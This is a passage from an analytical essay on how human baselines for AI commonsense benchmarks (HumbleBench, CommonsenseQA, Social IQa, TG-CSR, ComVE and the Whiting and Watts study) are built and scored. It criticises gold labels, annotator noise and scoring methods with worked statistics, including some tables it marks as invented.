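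Tong and colleagues conclude that people reject unsupported options more reliably than any of the models. But someone can choose "none of the above" more often either by being better at spotting when it is right or by being quicker to choose it in general. The usual way to separate these is a sensitivity score,

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

where $H$ is how often a person or model chooses "none of the above" when it is right, $F$ is how often they choose it when it is wrong, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Tong and colleagues used this measure to test a prompt that urged models to be cautious. The prompt made the models choose "none of the above" more often, but their average sensitivity fell slightly, from 1.15 to 1.02.

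The published human results don't include sensitivity, but the published rates are enough for a rough calculation. People had $H$ = 67.5% and $F$ = 7.6%, and Gemini-3-Flash had 52.5% and 3.3%. Both pairs give a sensitivity of about 1.9, and Gemini-2.5-Pro was almost level with them. The other large models ranged from about 1.1 to 1.6. People seem better than most of the models at spotting when every option is wrong, but their advantage over the two Gemini models looks more like a greater readiness to say that every option is wrong.

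## CommonsenseQA and Social IQa: items on which people reject the official answer

CommonsenseQA and Social IQa, both from 2019, have one gold label per item and no unknown-answer option. CommonsenseQA items have five options and Social IQa items have three. When people rated the options one at a time, they rated a different option above the gold label on more than a fifth of the items sampled from the two benchmarks. This makes it hard to interpret a model score above the human baseline on CommonsenseQA, which is about 89%.

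### How the items and the human scores came about

Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2019) built CommonsenseQA from ConceptNet, a database that links everyday concepts by relations such as "is found at". They picked a concept, such as "river", and three others with the same relation to it, such as "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley". A crowdworker then wrote one question for each of the three, so that the other two would be wrong. For "waterfall", the question was where on a river you can hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day. The worker also added two more wrong options, one from ConceptNet and one of their own. The benchmark has 12,247 questions, and ten workers wrote more than 85% of them.

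The check on these questions was lenient. Two other workers answered each one, and it stayed in if at least one of them chose the intended answer. If a proportion $p$ of people would choose the intended answer, the question survives with probability

$$1-(1-p)^2$$

With $p$ = 30%, that is 51%. A question whose official answer 70% of people reject therefore had an even chance of getting in.

For the human baseline, five crowdworkers who had not written any questions answered each of 100 random items, and their majority vote matched the gold label 88.9% of the time. They took no qualification test, so they were less selected than SWAG's workers. A vote on 100 items should give a whole percentage, so perhaps Talmor and colleagues left out one tied item, since 88 of 99 is 88.9%. The 95% Wilson interval is about 81% to 94%. The typical worker scored between 74%, if the workers' errors were independent,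 and 89%, if they all made the same errors.

Social IQa has about 38,000 questions on motives, feelings and likely next actions. One asks what Alex will want to do next after spilling food all over the floor (mop up). For *Social IQA*, Sap, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) had crowdworkers write the situations and the right answers. The same workers also wrote some of the wrong options. Others are right answers to a different question about the same situation, such as what happened before Alex spilled the food. These sound natural, but they can sometimes fit the original question too.

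The gold labels in Social IQa came from a vote. Three workers answered each item, and five more answered those in the development and test sets. Sap and colleagues discarded items without a majority, then used a classifier to remove the easier items from those two sets. Three new workers answered 900 items from each set and scored 86.9% on development and 84.4% on test. The difference is about 1.5 standard errors, so it may be due to chance. Sap and colleagues call these figures "human performance", which could mean the workers' average accuracy or the accuracy of their majority vote.

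One group of crowdworkers set these labels and another was scored against them, so a miss rate of 13% to 16% mostly shows how often the two groups disagree. Five votes are too few to settle a contested item, since an answer that only 40% of people favour still gets at least three of the five about a third of the time.

### Rating the options one at a time

In 2024, researchers tested the gold labels of both benchmarks by having people rate the plausibility of individual answer options rather than pick an answer. They collected 5,000 independent ratings on 250 items. If every option got the same number of ratings, the sample must have been 125 items from each benchmark with five ratings per option, since CommonsenseQA has five options per item and Social IQa has three (125 × (5 + 3) × 5 = 5,000).

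The gold label should be the option with the highest average rating, but on more than 20% of the items it was not. The researchers read these items and found many ambiguous questions and many options that did not fit the question. They also asked people to choose the best answer in the usual way, and people disagreed more when the two top-rated options had similar ratings.

Some of the mismatches must be due to chance, because an average of five ratings is not very precise. If people's ratings of an option have a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two options' averages has a standard error of 0.63 points. The next most plausible option will then average higher than the gold label about 21% of the time if the gold label is really half a point more plausible, and about 6% of the time if it is a full point more plausible. I would therefore read the 20% as the share of items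 whose gold label is not clearly the best option, rather than as an error rate.

People also choose the gold label more often than these ratings suggest. If a fifth of all CommonsenseQA items are mismatched, the vote of five must have chosen the gold label on nearly half of them to reach 88.9%, even if it got every other item right. Noise in the ratings explains part of this gap. But people who see all the options together can also work out which one the question writer had in mind, and pick it even if they find another answer more natural. A multiple-choice baseline counts these answers as correct.

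### Pork chops in Iowa

One CommonsenseQA item asks where you may be if you're buying pork chops at a corner shop. The gold label is "Iowa", and one of the options marked wrong is "town". Corner shops are in towns all over the world, and nothing in the question suggests Iowa. Presumably ConceptNet had linked pork chops to Iowa, and the crowdworker had to write a question with that answer.

Some items are faulty because the gold label is more specific than another option that is at least as good. Talmor and colleagues found that 31 of the 100 items they analysed had a gold label more specific than one of the wrong options. Many of these items are fine. For example, a well-used toy car is probably in the "child's room", which is more informative than "own home". But the reader has to guess how specific the writer wanted the answer to be.

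Other items have two right answers. *VarBench* (2024), a project that rewrites benchmark questions, lists 29 CommonsenseQA items as faulty. One asks what someone must do before they shop. The official answer is "get money", and the options marked wrong include "have money" and "bring cash".

An item that Social IQa's makers chose as an illustration has a different problem. Robin plays the hero in a school play and fights an angry villain to the death, and the question is how others would feel afterwards. The gold label is "hopeful that Robin will succeed", but by then the fight is over and there is nothing left to hope for. A person can still reach the gold label by elimination, because the other options are feeling sorry for the villain and feeling that Robin should lose. Someone who rated each option separately might well rate feeling sorry for the villain highest.

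### Items that call for an encyclopedia

Some CommonsenseQA items are not about common sense. In *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?*, Do, Li and colleagues (2024) separate commonsense knowledge, which people pick up from experience and rarely write down, from "referenced" knowledge, which they could look up. Three postgraduates with at least a year of experience in commonsense research and three hours of training for this task labelled 100 development items and classed 27% as referenced. When Do and colleagues extended the labelling to all 1,221 development items, the figure was 21.5%.

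That category is broad because it includes definitions and facts that nearly everyone knows. Do and colleagues therefore also counted the items that need encyclopedic or expert knowledge, which they consider certainly not common sense. These made up about 5% of the development set, or roughly 60 items.

Even if only 5% of items require encyclopedic knowledge, they matter for a lay baseline. Suppose laypeople get 90% of the ordinary items right. If they can only guess among five options on the other 5%, their overall score drops by about 3.5 points, and if they get half of them right, it drops by 2. A model trained on an encyclopedia doesn't lose those points, so it could beat the laypeople by 2 or 3 points with the same common sense. A vote among five workers recovers some of the loss if two know the answer and the others' guesses are spread across the options.

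Do and colleagues also found that language models did better on referenced items than on commonsense ones, by 5 to 7 points for three of the four models they tested on CommonsenseQA. These gaps are in the expected direction but are weak evidence, because each has a standard error of 5 to 6 points. That estimate assumes 67 referenced and 233 commonsense items, which fit the published percentages.

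### What a score above 89% can mean

In *Human Parity on CommonsenseQA* (December 2021), Xu, Zhu and colleagues reported a score of 89.4%, half a point above the human baseline. That gap is about six questions on a test set of around 1,200, and the human score is uncertain by about 6 points in either direction. The 89.4% came from a majority vote of 39 models. Their best single model scored 86.1%, which is below the score from a vote of five people but may be above the typical worker's.

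The models also had help that reflected how the benchmark was made. Before answering, each one received ConceptNet entries, dictionary definitions and similar training questions with their gold labels. The benchmark's questions came from ConceptNet, and in a check for *CommonsenseVIS* (2023), a tool for analysing language models, an outside specialist judged that ConceptNet covered the knowledge needed for 91 of 100 sampled items.

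ConceptNet may also reveal one of the wrong options. For the question "What has a surface with many sides?", it links "surface" to "tetrahedron", "object", "geometry problem" and "lake", but not to "triangle". Xu and colleagues explain that this helps the model rule out "triangle", because a triangle has no surface. A less favorable explanation is that the worker made up "triangle". Four of the five options in each item came from the same ConceptNet relation and the fifth did not, so a missing link can identify the invented option regardless of the question.

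Faulty gold labels make a high score harder still to interpret. Let $f$ be the proportion of items on which the gold label is not the option most people find best. A model that always chooses what most people would choose scores $1-f$. If a model's score $s$ is higher than that, it must have chosen the gold label on at least this proportion of the rejected items:

$$\frac{s-(1-f)}{f}$$

If most people reject the gold label on 15% of items ($f$ = 15%), a model that scores 95% must have given the gold label on at least two-thirds of those items.

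A model is sometimes right to choose an official answer that people reject, because the item needs a fact that most people don't know. Sometimes two options are equally good and the model picks the official one by luck, though luck should give it only about half of those items. Otherwise, the most likely explanation is that the model has learned how the question writers think, for example that they tend to prefer the more specific answer. This is fairly easy to learn from CommonsenseQA, because so few people wrote most of the questions and the training and test items come from a random split.

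An invented test of 100 items shows how a model can come out on top in this way:

| Who answers | 85 sound items | 5 items on specialist facts | 10 items whose gold label most people reject | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vote of five laypeople | 84 | 3 | 2 | 89 |
| Reader with perfect judgment and an encyclopedia | 85 | 5 | 0 | 90 |
| Model trained on the gold labels | 80 | 5 | 7 | 92 |

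The model gets the highest score although it misses five questions that almost anyone could answer. Researchers could make this obvious by reporting the columns separately. A lead would be evidence of better reasoning if it held on the sound items, rather than coming only from the last column.

Models without special training on a benchmark don't seem to have these habits to the same degree. The 2024 plausibility study found that language models' accuracy on the mismatched items was low and varied a lot. In *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, averaged about 78% on CommonsenseQA. Some of the ten were weak, so the best of them scored higher than that, but the average is still far below the score of a 2021 system built from much smaller models. I doubt that the older system had more common sense.

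A faulty label therefore usually lowers a strong model's score. In *Stands to Reason* (2025), a study of idiom detection, annotators reviewed the cases in which models disagreed with the gold label. For the larger models, they accepted a large proportion of the disputed answers as valid. As models improve, valid answers make up a larger share of their remaining "errors", so small differences between the best scores become less informative.

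### Whether to drop the contested items

The obvious remedy is to remove the contested items, since marking people or models wrong on an item with no defensible single answer only adds noise. Chizhov and colleagues want the correct option to be a substantially better fit than the others, and Vendrow and colleagues dropped badly written questions so that the remaining errors would be the models' own. Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues (2025), in *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?*, found duplicated items, ambiguous wording and implausible answers in Social IQa. Their filtered version keeps about 1,300 of roughly 2,000 items.

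Removing items can change which model ranks first. Across 12 benchmarks, Balepur and colleagues used language models to flag items that broke two or more rules of good question writing. Without those items, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third place to first and Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from second to fourth. Removing items at random changed the rankings less. Balepur and colleagues also argue that if a benchmark should test how models cope with sloppy wording, because real users write that way, test makers should introduce it systematically.

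But filtering a benchmark does not necessarily make it more useful. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested 23 models on Social IQa and on its filtered version. The models' ranking hardly changed, and the filtered scores were no better at predicting performance on other tasks, such as identifying a character's false beliefs. The ranking was probably stable because the models differed widely in ability, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. In the other study, the top three models were within 1.3 points of each other, so a small change was enough to reorder them.

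Filtering 2,000 items down to 1,300 makes the standard error about 24% larger. It also raises the human baseline, so the old one no longer applies. On the few Social IQa items without flagged writing errors, the ten models Balepur and colleagues tested averaged 97%, but this can't be compared with the human score of 84% to 87%, because nobody has scored people on those items alone.

Ying and colleagues make the better argument for keeping contested items, which is that they can be used to test whether a model's judgments resemble people's. This would require replacing the single gold label with the distribution of human answers, and scoring a model on how closely its confidence in each answer matches the share of people who chose it.

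I think the two arguments apply to different items. The pork chop question reflects only what was in ConceptNet, not how people think, and should be removed. The shopping question should be removed too, unless "get money", "have money" and "bring cash" all count as correct. An item is worth keeping, but not with one official answer, if the question is clear and people really do differ, as they might about how someone feels after losing an argument. Someone has to read each item to tell the two kinds apart, because agreement is low in both cases.

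## TG-CSR and ComVE: disagreement among researchers and among crowdworkers

Most commonsense benchmarks provide one gold label per item and no record of how many people disagreed with it. In *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) collected this information for two benchmarks. Six researchers and doctoral students labelled TG-CSR, and 244 crowdworkers labelled ComVE.

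Researchers and crowdworkers disagreed among themselves at about the same rate. The published figures imply that two people from the research group gave different answers to the same item 15% to 19% of the time, and that two crowdworkers did so 18% of the time. Because the two groups answered different questions in different formats, this comparison can't settle whether experts are more consistent than laypeople about common sense.

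### Level, pattern and system noise

The method comes from *Noise*, a 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. They define noise as variability in judgments that should be identical, such as the sentences that different judges would give for the same crime. A noise audit gives the same cases to many people and measures how much their decisions differ, which doesn't require knowing the right answers.

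The audit starts from a table with one row per annotator and one column per item. In this invented example, four people mark five sentences as plausible (1) or implausible (0):

| Annotator | He puts on socks before shoes | She washes plates in the sink | A cat opens a door | A child drinks coffee | He drives a bathtub to work | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
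| Ben | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Cara | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Dev | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.55 |

Level noise is how much the annotators differ in their overall readiness to say yes. It is the standard deviation (SD) of the row averages:

$$\text{level noise} = SD(\text{average label of each annotator})$$

Here it is 0.09, because Dev is a little stricter than the others.

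Pattern noise is meant to capture differences that depend on the case. A judge may be harsh in general but lenient towards white-collar criminals. In the table, Ana and Ben say yes equally often, but Ana accepts the cat and Ben accepts the coffee. Kejriwal and colleagues first define it as the standard deviation of the column averages:

$$\text{pattern noise} = SD(\text{average label of each item})$$

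This is 0.40 in the example. System noise is the standard deviation of all 20 labels together, which is 0.50, and the three are related by

$$\text{system noise}^2 = \text{level noise}^2 + \text{pattern noise}^2 + \text{residual}$$

In the example, that is 0.2475 = 0.0075 + 0.16 + 0.08.

### Why the researchers changed the definition

The trouble with this version of pattern noise is that it isn't zero when everyone agrees. Suppose a benchmark has 60 plausible sentences and 40 implausible ones, and every annotator labels all 100 the same way. The column averages are then 60 ones and 40 zeros, and their standard deviation is

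$$\sqrt{\frac{60\,(1-0.6)^2+40\,(0-0.6)^2}{100}} \approx 0.49$$

With 90 plausible sentences and 10 implausible ones, it would be 0.3. These numbers describe the mix of items in the benchmark and do not measure disagreement.

Kejriwal and colleagues therefore added a modified version. They first take the standard deviation of the labels within each item, which is zero if everyone agrees on that item, and then the standard deviation of those values:

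$$\text{modified pattern noise} = SD(SD(\text{labels of item }1), \ldots, SD(\text{labels of item }m))$$

With perfect agreement this is always 0. In the invented table, the five inner values are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.43 and 0, so the result is 0.23. Replacing the original pattern noise with 0.23 in the equation above, and keeping the same residual, gives a modified system noise of 0.37.

The modified version also has a flaw. If six annotators split 3–3 on every item, all the inner values are 0.5 and modified pattern noise is zero, even though the annotators disagree about as much as they can. Kejriwal and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that the disagreement would then show up in the residual.

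The residual is also closer to what the book means by pattern noise. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, an editorial for cancer specialists, give the book's equation as system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise², with no residual. In that equation, system noise covers only differences between judgments of the same case. If every annotator labels every item, the variation left after removing differences between items is exactly level noise² plus the residual, so the residual is the book's pattern noise, squared. In the invented table, pattern noise is √0.08, or 0.28.

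### Six researchers and 244 crowdworkers

TG-CSR stands for Theoretically-Grounded Commonsense Reasoning. In *A Theoretically Grounded Benchmark for Semantic Evaluation of Machine Common Sense*, Santos, Shen and colleagues (2022) wrote questions about four situations (a holiday abroad, a camping trip, bad weather and a dental cleaning), each with a short backstory, such as Chloe planning three weeks in Europe with friends. Each item pairs a question with one candidate answer. For "How long might it take to set up a small tent?", the candidates include "1 hour" and "9 days".

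Annotators saw nearly every item in two formats. In one, they rated how well the answer fitted the question as 1 (bad fit), 2 (not sure), 3 (good fit) or 4 (very good fit). In the other, they marked a sentence such as "It takes 1 hour to set up a small tent" as true or false. The audit's total of 2,379 items counts both formats, so there are about 1,190 different items.

Three of the six annotators were doctoral students and the other three were researchers on the study. Kejriwal and colleagues describe this as the higher-quality, laboratory setting, though the annotators worked on their own computers wherever they liked. The annotators took 15 to 35 minutes for each batch of 224 to 340 items, or about 3 to 9 seconds per item.

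The benchmark's developers had already dropped items they couldn't agree on, after debating questions such as what to pack in a suitcase and whether wine belongs at a picnic. This filtering probably makes the developers look more consistent than they are.

ComVE (Commonsense Validation and Explanation) comes from a competition that Wang, Liang and colleagues (2020) describe in *SemEval-2020 Task 4*. For each item, a crowdworker wrote two similar sentences, one that makes sense and one that doesn't, such as "He drinks milk" and "He drinks apple". The dataset's creators checked the submissions and accepted about 30%. The gold label therefore reflects one writer's intention, approved by the creators, and marks only which sentence makes less sense than the other.

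For the audit, Kejriwal and colleagues split 1,000 of these pairs into 2,000 single sentences. Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw one sentence at a time and marked it plausible or implausible. Five people labelled each sentence, for a total of 10,000 labels. The average worker labelled 41 sentences, and the busiest labelled 258.

### How much people disagreed

The table gives the noise figures for TG-CSR in both formats. The last two columns convert the published figures into the share of items on which two of the six annotators, picked at random, gave different answers.

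| Situation | Level noise, ratings | Level noise, true/false | Modified pattern noise, ratings | Modified pattern noise, true/false | Two people differ, ratings | Two people differ, true/false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holiday abroad | 0.035 | 0.046 | 0.224 | 0.229 | 15% | 16% |
| Camping | 0.064 | 0.021 | 0.225 | 0.222 | 15% | 15% |
| Bad weather | 0.162 | 0.051 | 0.234 | 0.223 | 18% | 15% |
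| Dental cleaning | 0.066 | 0.024 | 0.230 | 0.228 | 19% | 17% |

Pattern noise is several times larger than level noise nearly everywhere. The annotators said yes about equally often, but to different items.

Kejriwal and colleagues treat the residual, which ranges from 0.047 to 0.073, as a minor extra source of noise about as large as level noise. The two can't be compared directly, because the residual is a squared quantity and level noise is not. The square root of the residual is 0.22 to 0.27, several times the level noise in most cases. In seven of the eight datasets, the residual is also larger than the square of modified pattern noise. Their main conclusion still holds after this correction, because the residual is what the book calls pattern noise.

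The crowdworkers' results were similar, with pattern noise again the largest part. All five workers agreed on 1,249 sentences, four of five agreed on 497, and the other 254 split 3–2. These counts imply that two workers who labelled the same sentence disagreed 17.6% of the time on average.

Some sentences were also much more contested than others. If every worker had made independent mistakes at the same rate on every sentence, the same overall disagreement would have produced about 1,200 unanimous sentences, 650 with one dissenter and 150 that split 3–2. The real data have about 100 more 3–2 splits. Workers disagreed, for example, about "a dog plays volleyball". Kejriwal and colleagues suggest that athletic dog owners might find it plausible, but this is a guess, as they knew very little about the workers. They think benchmarks should keep such differences.

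Level noise was higher among the crowdworkers at first, but it fell below 0.05 when Kejriwal and colleagues kept only workers who had labelled many sentences. Most of this fall would happen even if all the workers were identical, so it is weak evidence that experienced workers are more consistent. Each worker got a random set of sentences, about half of them plausible, so the average label of a worker with $n$ sentences varies by chance with a standard deviation of about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.16 for 10 sentences, 0.08 for 41 and 0.05 for 100. The TG-CSR annotators all labelled nearly everything, so chance doesn't inflate their level noise in this way, and the two sets of figures aren't comparable.

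The TG-CSR figures have a different weakness. They come from six people, and a standard deviation estimated from six values is very imprecise. If the annotators' levels are normally distributed, an estimate of 0.05 is compatible with a true value between 0.03 and 0.12.

### One annotator against the rest

To see how noise affects a human baseline, Kejriwal and colleagues scored each annotator against the majority vote of the rest. On TG-CSR, where each annotator was scored against the majority vote of five others, accuracy was usually above 85%, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 3 to 5 points.

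This score depends on the measure as well as the people. Santos and colleagues had already reported a human baseline of only 80.5% for the holiday items. They made the same kind of comparison but scored it with F1, which ignores items that both sides marked "no". If a person and the vote both say yes on 24% of items and differ on 12%, accuracy is 88% and F1 is 80%. The best model they tested in 2022 had an F1 of 60.3%, so comparing it with a human accuracy of 88% would exaggerate the gap between model and human.

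Most of the crowdworkers with at least 60 labels scored a little over 90%. Their intervals were wider, usually about 15 points from end to end, because each worker answered fewer items, so the width isn't a sign that laypeople are noisier. At 90% accuracy, the simple formula gives an interval 15 points wide for 60 sentences and 7 points wide for 300 items. Kejriwal and colleagues argue that the number of labels can't be the whole explanation, since some workers with fewer than 100 labels had narrow intervals. Those workers may have scored close to 100%, where the simple formula makes intervals too narrow.

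When five workers split 3–2, leaving out one of the three creates a 2–2 tie, and the researchers dropped those cases. Leaving out one of the two produces a 3–1 vote against that person, who is marked wrong. On the 254 most contested sentences, then, a worker could only lose points. Dropping ties gives an average score of about 89% over all the labels, while counting each tie as half right would give 86%. The problem is worse in TG-CSR, where all six annotators are marked wrong when they split 3–3.

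These scores are far below the original human baseline for ComVE, which was 99.1%. Wang and colleagues didn't report how many people that figure was based on, and it came from trial items that weren't in the competition's test set. Participants saw both sentences of each pair and picked the one that made less sense. This is easier than judging a sentence alone, because they don't have to decide how odd a sentence must be to count as nonsensical.

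The statistical model behind the sensitivity score (used earlier for HumbleBench) gives a rough estimate of how much the format matters. Under that model, someone who judges single sentences with 90% accuracy would choose correctly from a pair about 96% of the time. Voting, easier items or more careful people could explain the rest of the difference between human scores on single sentences and on pairs. The best system in the competition scored 97.0% on pairs, which is 2 points below the human baseline but would be well ahead of people if compared with the crowdworkers' scores on single sentences.

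### "Not sure" counted as "bad fit"

Before analysing the rated TG-CSR items, the researchers converted ratings of 3 and 4 to 1 and ratings of 1 and 2 to 0. They therefore counted an annotator who was "not sure" whether an answer fitted as having rejected it. Santos, Mulvehill and colleagues (2023) used the same conversion to set TG-CSR's gold labels.

This conversion can produce a gold label that no annotator chose. If two annotators rate an answer "very good fit" and the other four are "not sure", the converted labels are two ones and four zeros, so the answer is labeled wrong although no one thought it was a bad fit. Without the unsure ratings, it would be labeled right.

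The conversion also counts a "not sure" rating as correct when the other annotators reject the answer and as wrong when they accept it. Rejected answers are more common, at least among the holiday items, where only about 30% of the converted labels are ones. A person who rated every holiday answer "not sure" would have matched the gold label about 70% of the time.

Merging probably distorts the noise figures too. If one annotator rates an answer "not sure" and another rates it "bad fit", they count as agreeing, but if the second rates it "good fit", they count as fully disagreeing. People who often use "not sure" will also look stricter than the rest, which adds to level noise. Level noise was higher with ratings than with true/false labels in three of the four situations, with the largest gap for bad weather (0.162 against 0.051). Kejriwal and colleagues attribute this to the simpler scale,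 and argue that the conversion can't explain it because they converted the ratings before measuring noise. But the conversion itself could cause the difference if one or two annotators used "not sure" more than the others.

Santos and colleagues published every annotator's original ratings, so anyone can recalculate the noise with "not sure" treated as missing and see how much of the difference remains. The same check isn't possible for ComVE, because its crowdworkers had to choose between plausible and implausible.

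### ChatGPT on sentences that divide people

Kejriwal and colleagues also tested ChatGPT on the single ComVE sentences, using a version that predates the study's publication in April 2024. They randomly chose 100 sentences from each of three groups: those on which all five workers agreed, those with one dissenter and those that split 3–2. They scored ChatGPT against the crowd's majority vote and against the released gold labels. The table also shows the five workers' average score against their own majority vote, which is determined by the size of the split.

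| Workers' split | Sentences in the audit | Average worker against the vote | ChatGPT against the vote | ChatGPT against the released labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5–0 | 1,249 | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| 4–1 | 497 | 80% | 90% | 86% |
| 3–2 | 254 | 60% | 70% | 76% |
| All, weighted by group size | 2,000 | 90% | 91% | 90% |

ChatGPT was much less accurate on the contested sentences. With either set of labels, its accuracy on the 3–2 group differed from that on each of the other groups at the 90% significance level. The gap between 86% and 76% would narrowly miss significance at the more usual 95% level.

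A low score on the 3–2 sentences is weak evidence about a system's common sense. If a share $p$ of laypeople would call a sentence plausible, and five of them happen to split 3–2, the probability that the majority chose "plausible" is $p$. ChatGPT scored 70% on these sentences, which is what a system that always gave the more popular answer would score on average if laypeople as a whole were divided 70–30 on each one.

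ChatGPT's score differed by 4 points in one group and 6 in another depending on whether it was graded against the crowd's vote or the released labels. Kejriwal and colleagues cite this as evidence that labelling noise changes performance estimates. But the differences go in opposite directions and nearly cancel in the weighted total, which is 90.6% against the crowd's vote and 90.4% against the released labels.

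The weighted total, which is uncertain by about 3 points either way, would support a claim that ChatGPT matched the average crowdworker on these sentences. But ChatGPT disagreed with people on about 5% of the sentences on which all five workers agreed (Wilson interval 2% to 11%), and it made up for this by siding with the majority more often than individual workers did on the contested sentences. Errors on unanimous sentences are better evidence of missing common sense than errors on contested ones, and a single accuracy figure does not separate the two.

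*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) goes further and classes items without a stable single best answer as poor benchmark items, though possibly still useful for training. Kejriwal and colleagues prefer to keep such items and, like Declerck and colleagues, want benchmark makers to publish all the labels so that others can score models with and without the contested items. Keeping the items and publishing the labels seems better for ComVE, because only an eighth of its sentences are contested and the table above could not be made without the individual labels.

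### Whether expertise made a difference

Kejriwal and colleagues see the similar noise in the two settings as a sign that their result is robust. That is reasonable if they mean only that people disagree about commonsense items in both. It doesn't show that researchers and crowdworkers are equally consistent, because the settings also differed in almost every other way. Researchers wrote the TG-CSR items, filtered them and set them in a shared story, while crowdworkers wrote the ComVE sentences, which stand alone. Half of the TG-CSR labels started as four-point ratings.

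These differences could easily hide a large effect of expertise. In the table below, the figures for researchers on TG-CSR and crowdworkers on ComVE are rounded from the audit, and the other two are invented.

| Chance that two people differ | TG-CSR items | ComVE sentences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers and doctoral students | 16% | 9% (invented) |
| Crowdworkers | 26% (invented) | 18% |

If the invented figures were right, researchers would be much more consistent than crowdworkers on both benchmarks. The audit would have found the same near-tie in that case or if all four figures were about 17%.

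As a next step, Kejriwal and colleagues propose making one of the missing measurements by collecting five labels per item on Mechanical Turk for the true/false version of TG-CSR. Those labels could then be compared with the researchers' on the same items in the same format. The items would still favour the researchers, because the benchmark's makers had already dropped the ones they couldn't agree on.

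A better test of expertise would give researchers and crowdworkers the same instructions and format, using new items that neither group had written or filtered. Results for the benchmark's creators should be kept separate from those for other researchers. Training a third group, made up of randomly chosen laypeople, would show how much of any difference comes from learning the labelling rules.

Researchers should also be scored against a vote of laypeople, and laypeople against a vote of the same number of researchers. Scoring each annotator against the rest of their own group measures only how consistent the group is. Six researchers could agree perfectly on answers that most laypeople reject, and both groups could still score highly.

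Six people per group would be too few to reliably detect a 5-point gap between two groups. If people's true scores vary with a standard deviation of 6 points, as in the earlier invented example, and each person answers the same 100 items, an 80% chance of detecting that gap requires about 30 people per group. That is 6,000 labels in total, fewer than the 10,000 that Kejriwal and colleagues collected for ComVE, although 30 researchers would be harder to recruit than 30 crowdworkers.

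## Whiting and Watts: common sense measured as agreement in a population

Every benchmark covered so far marks people against an official answer, and the scores become hard to interpret when people reject that answer. Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts, computational social scientists at the University of Pennsylvania, used no official answers in *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense* (Whiting and Watts, 2024). They showed people claims such as "A ball is round" and asked them whether they agreed and whether they thought most other people would. People score well if they hold the majority's view and know what it is.

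Whiting and Watts wanted to avoid a circular definition. Common sense is usually defined as what all sensible people know, but the main sign that someone is sensible is that they have common sense, as *How “Common” is Common Sense?* points out in a piece from CSSLab, the research group Watts directs. Benchmark makers face the same circularity when they choose people to set the gold labels.

### Scoring people and claims

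A person's consensus score is the share of claims on which their own view matches the majority's. Their awareness score is the share on which they correctly predict the majority's view, whatever they think themselves. Whiting and Watts combine the two into a score they call commonsensicality:

$$\text{commonsensicality} = \sqrt{\text{consensus} \times \text{awareness}}$$

Each claim gets a score from the same formula, with different inputs. If a share $p$ of people agree with a claim, its consensus is $2\,|p-0.5|$, which is 0 for an even split and 1 if everyone agrees or everyone disagrees. Its awareness is the share of people who correctly predict the majority's view.

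In this invented example, five people judge four claims. Each cell gives the person's own view, then their guess about most other people.

| Person | A dropped glass tends to break | Rush hour slows traffic | Early risers get more done | Arriving early for dinner is rude | Person's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eve | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes | no / no | 100% |
| Finn | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes | 75% |
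| Gita | yes / yes | yes / yes | no / yes | no / no | 87% |
| Hugo | yes / yes | no / yes | no / no | no / yes | 50% |
| Iris | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / no | yes / no | 75% |
| Claim's score | 100% | 77% | 35% | 35% | |

The majority accepts every claim except the one about dinner. Gita holds the majority's view on three of the four claims and predicts it on all four, so she scores √(0.75 × 1), or 87%. She doubts that early risers get more done but knows that most people believe it. The claim about early risers scores 35%, because 60% of people agree with it (a consensus of 0.2) and three of the five guess the majority's view.

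Whiting and Watts also measure how much a group believes in common. They find the largest share of people, $p$, who gave the same answers to both questions on a given share of the claims, $q$. In the example, everyone gives the same answers about the glass. Four people also match on rush hour, so $p$ is 80% when $q$ is 50%. The largest group that matches on three claims has two people, and no two people match on all four, although Eve has a perfect score.

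### 2,046 people and 4,407 claims

Whiting and Watts recruited 2,141 people on Mechanical Turk in September 2022. They kept the 2,046 who said they had answered honestly and who had taken two psychological tests, one on reading emotions from photographs of eyes and one made of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Nearly all lived in the United States, and 62% had at least a four-year degree. Each person judged 50 random claims, which gave about 23 ratings per claim.

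The 4,407 claims came from news articles, political campaign emails, books of aphorisms, two databases built for AI (one of them ConceptNet, the source of CommonsenseQA), and people the researchers asked to write them. Someone had presented each claim as self-evident, or at least as plausible enough to persuade others.

The median score was 79% for people and 70% for claims. If nine in ten people correctly predict the majority's view of a claim that scores 70%, about 77% of people hold that view.

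Plain facts about the physical world were the most widely shared. Facts scored 9.4 points higher than opinions on average, and literal statements scored higher than figures of speech. *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, Liu's (2024) seminar slides on the study, lists technology, natural science and geography among the high-scoring subjects and philosophy, social science and religion among the low-scoring ones. People also overestimated agreement on religion. Claims that people wrote when asked directly scored higher than claims others had used in arguments.

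The collective measure needed every person's answer to every claim, about 9 million in all. The 102,300 ratings covered only about 1% of these, so Whiting and Watts trained a statistical model to predict the rest. Among 50 claims taken from across the range of scores, about 8% of people shared the same answers on a quarter of the claims, and almost nobody did on half of them. According to Liu, these figures are probably too high because the model tended to overestimate agreement.

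The measure is very strict, so the 8% is compatible with wide agreement on individual claims. If 82% of people gave the most popular answer to each of 12 or 13 claims, and their answers were independent, only about 8% would give it on all of them.

### Can anyone be an expert?

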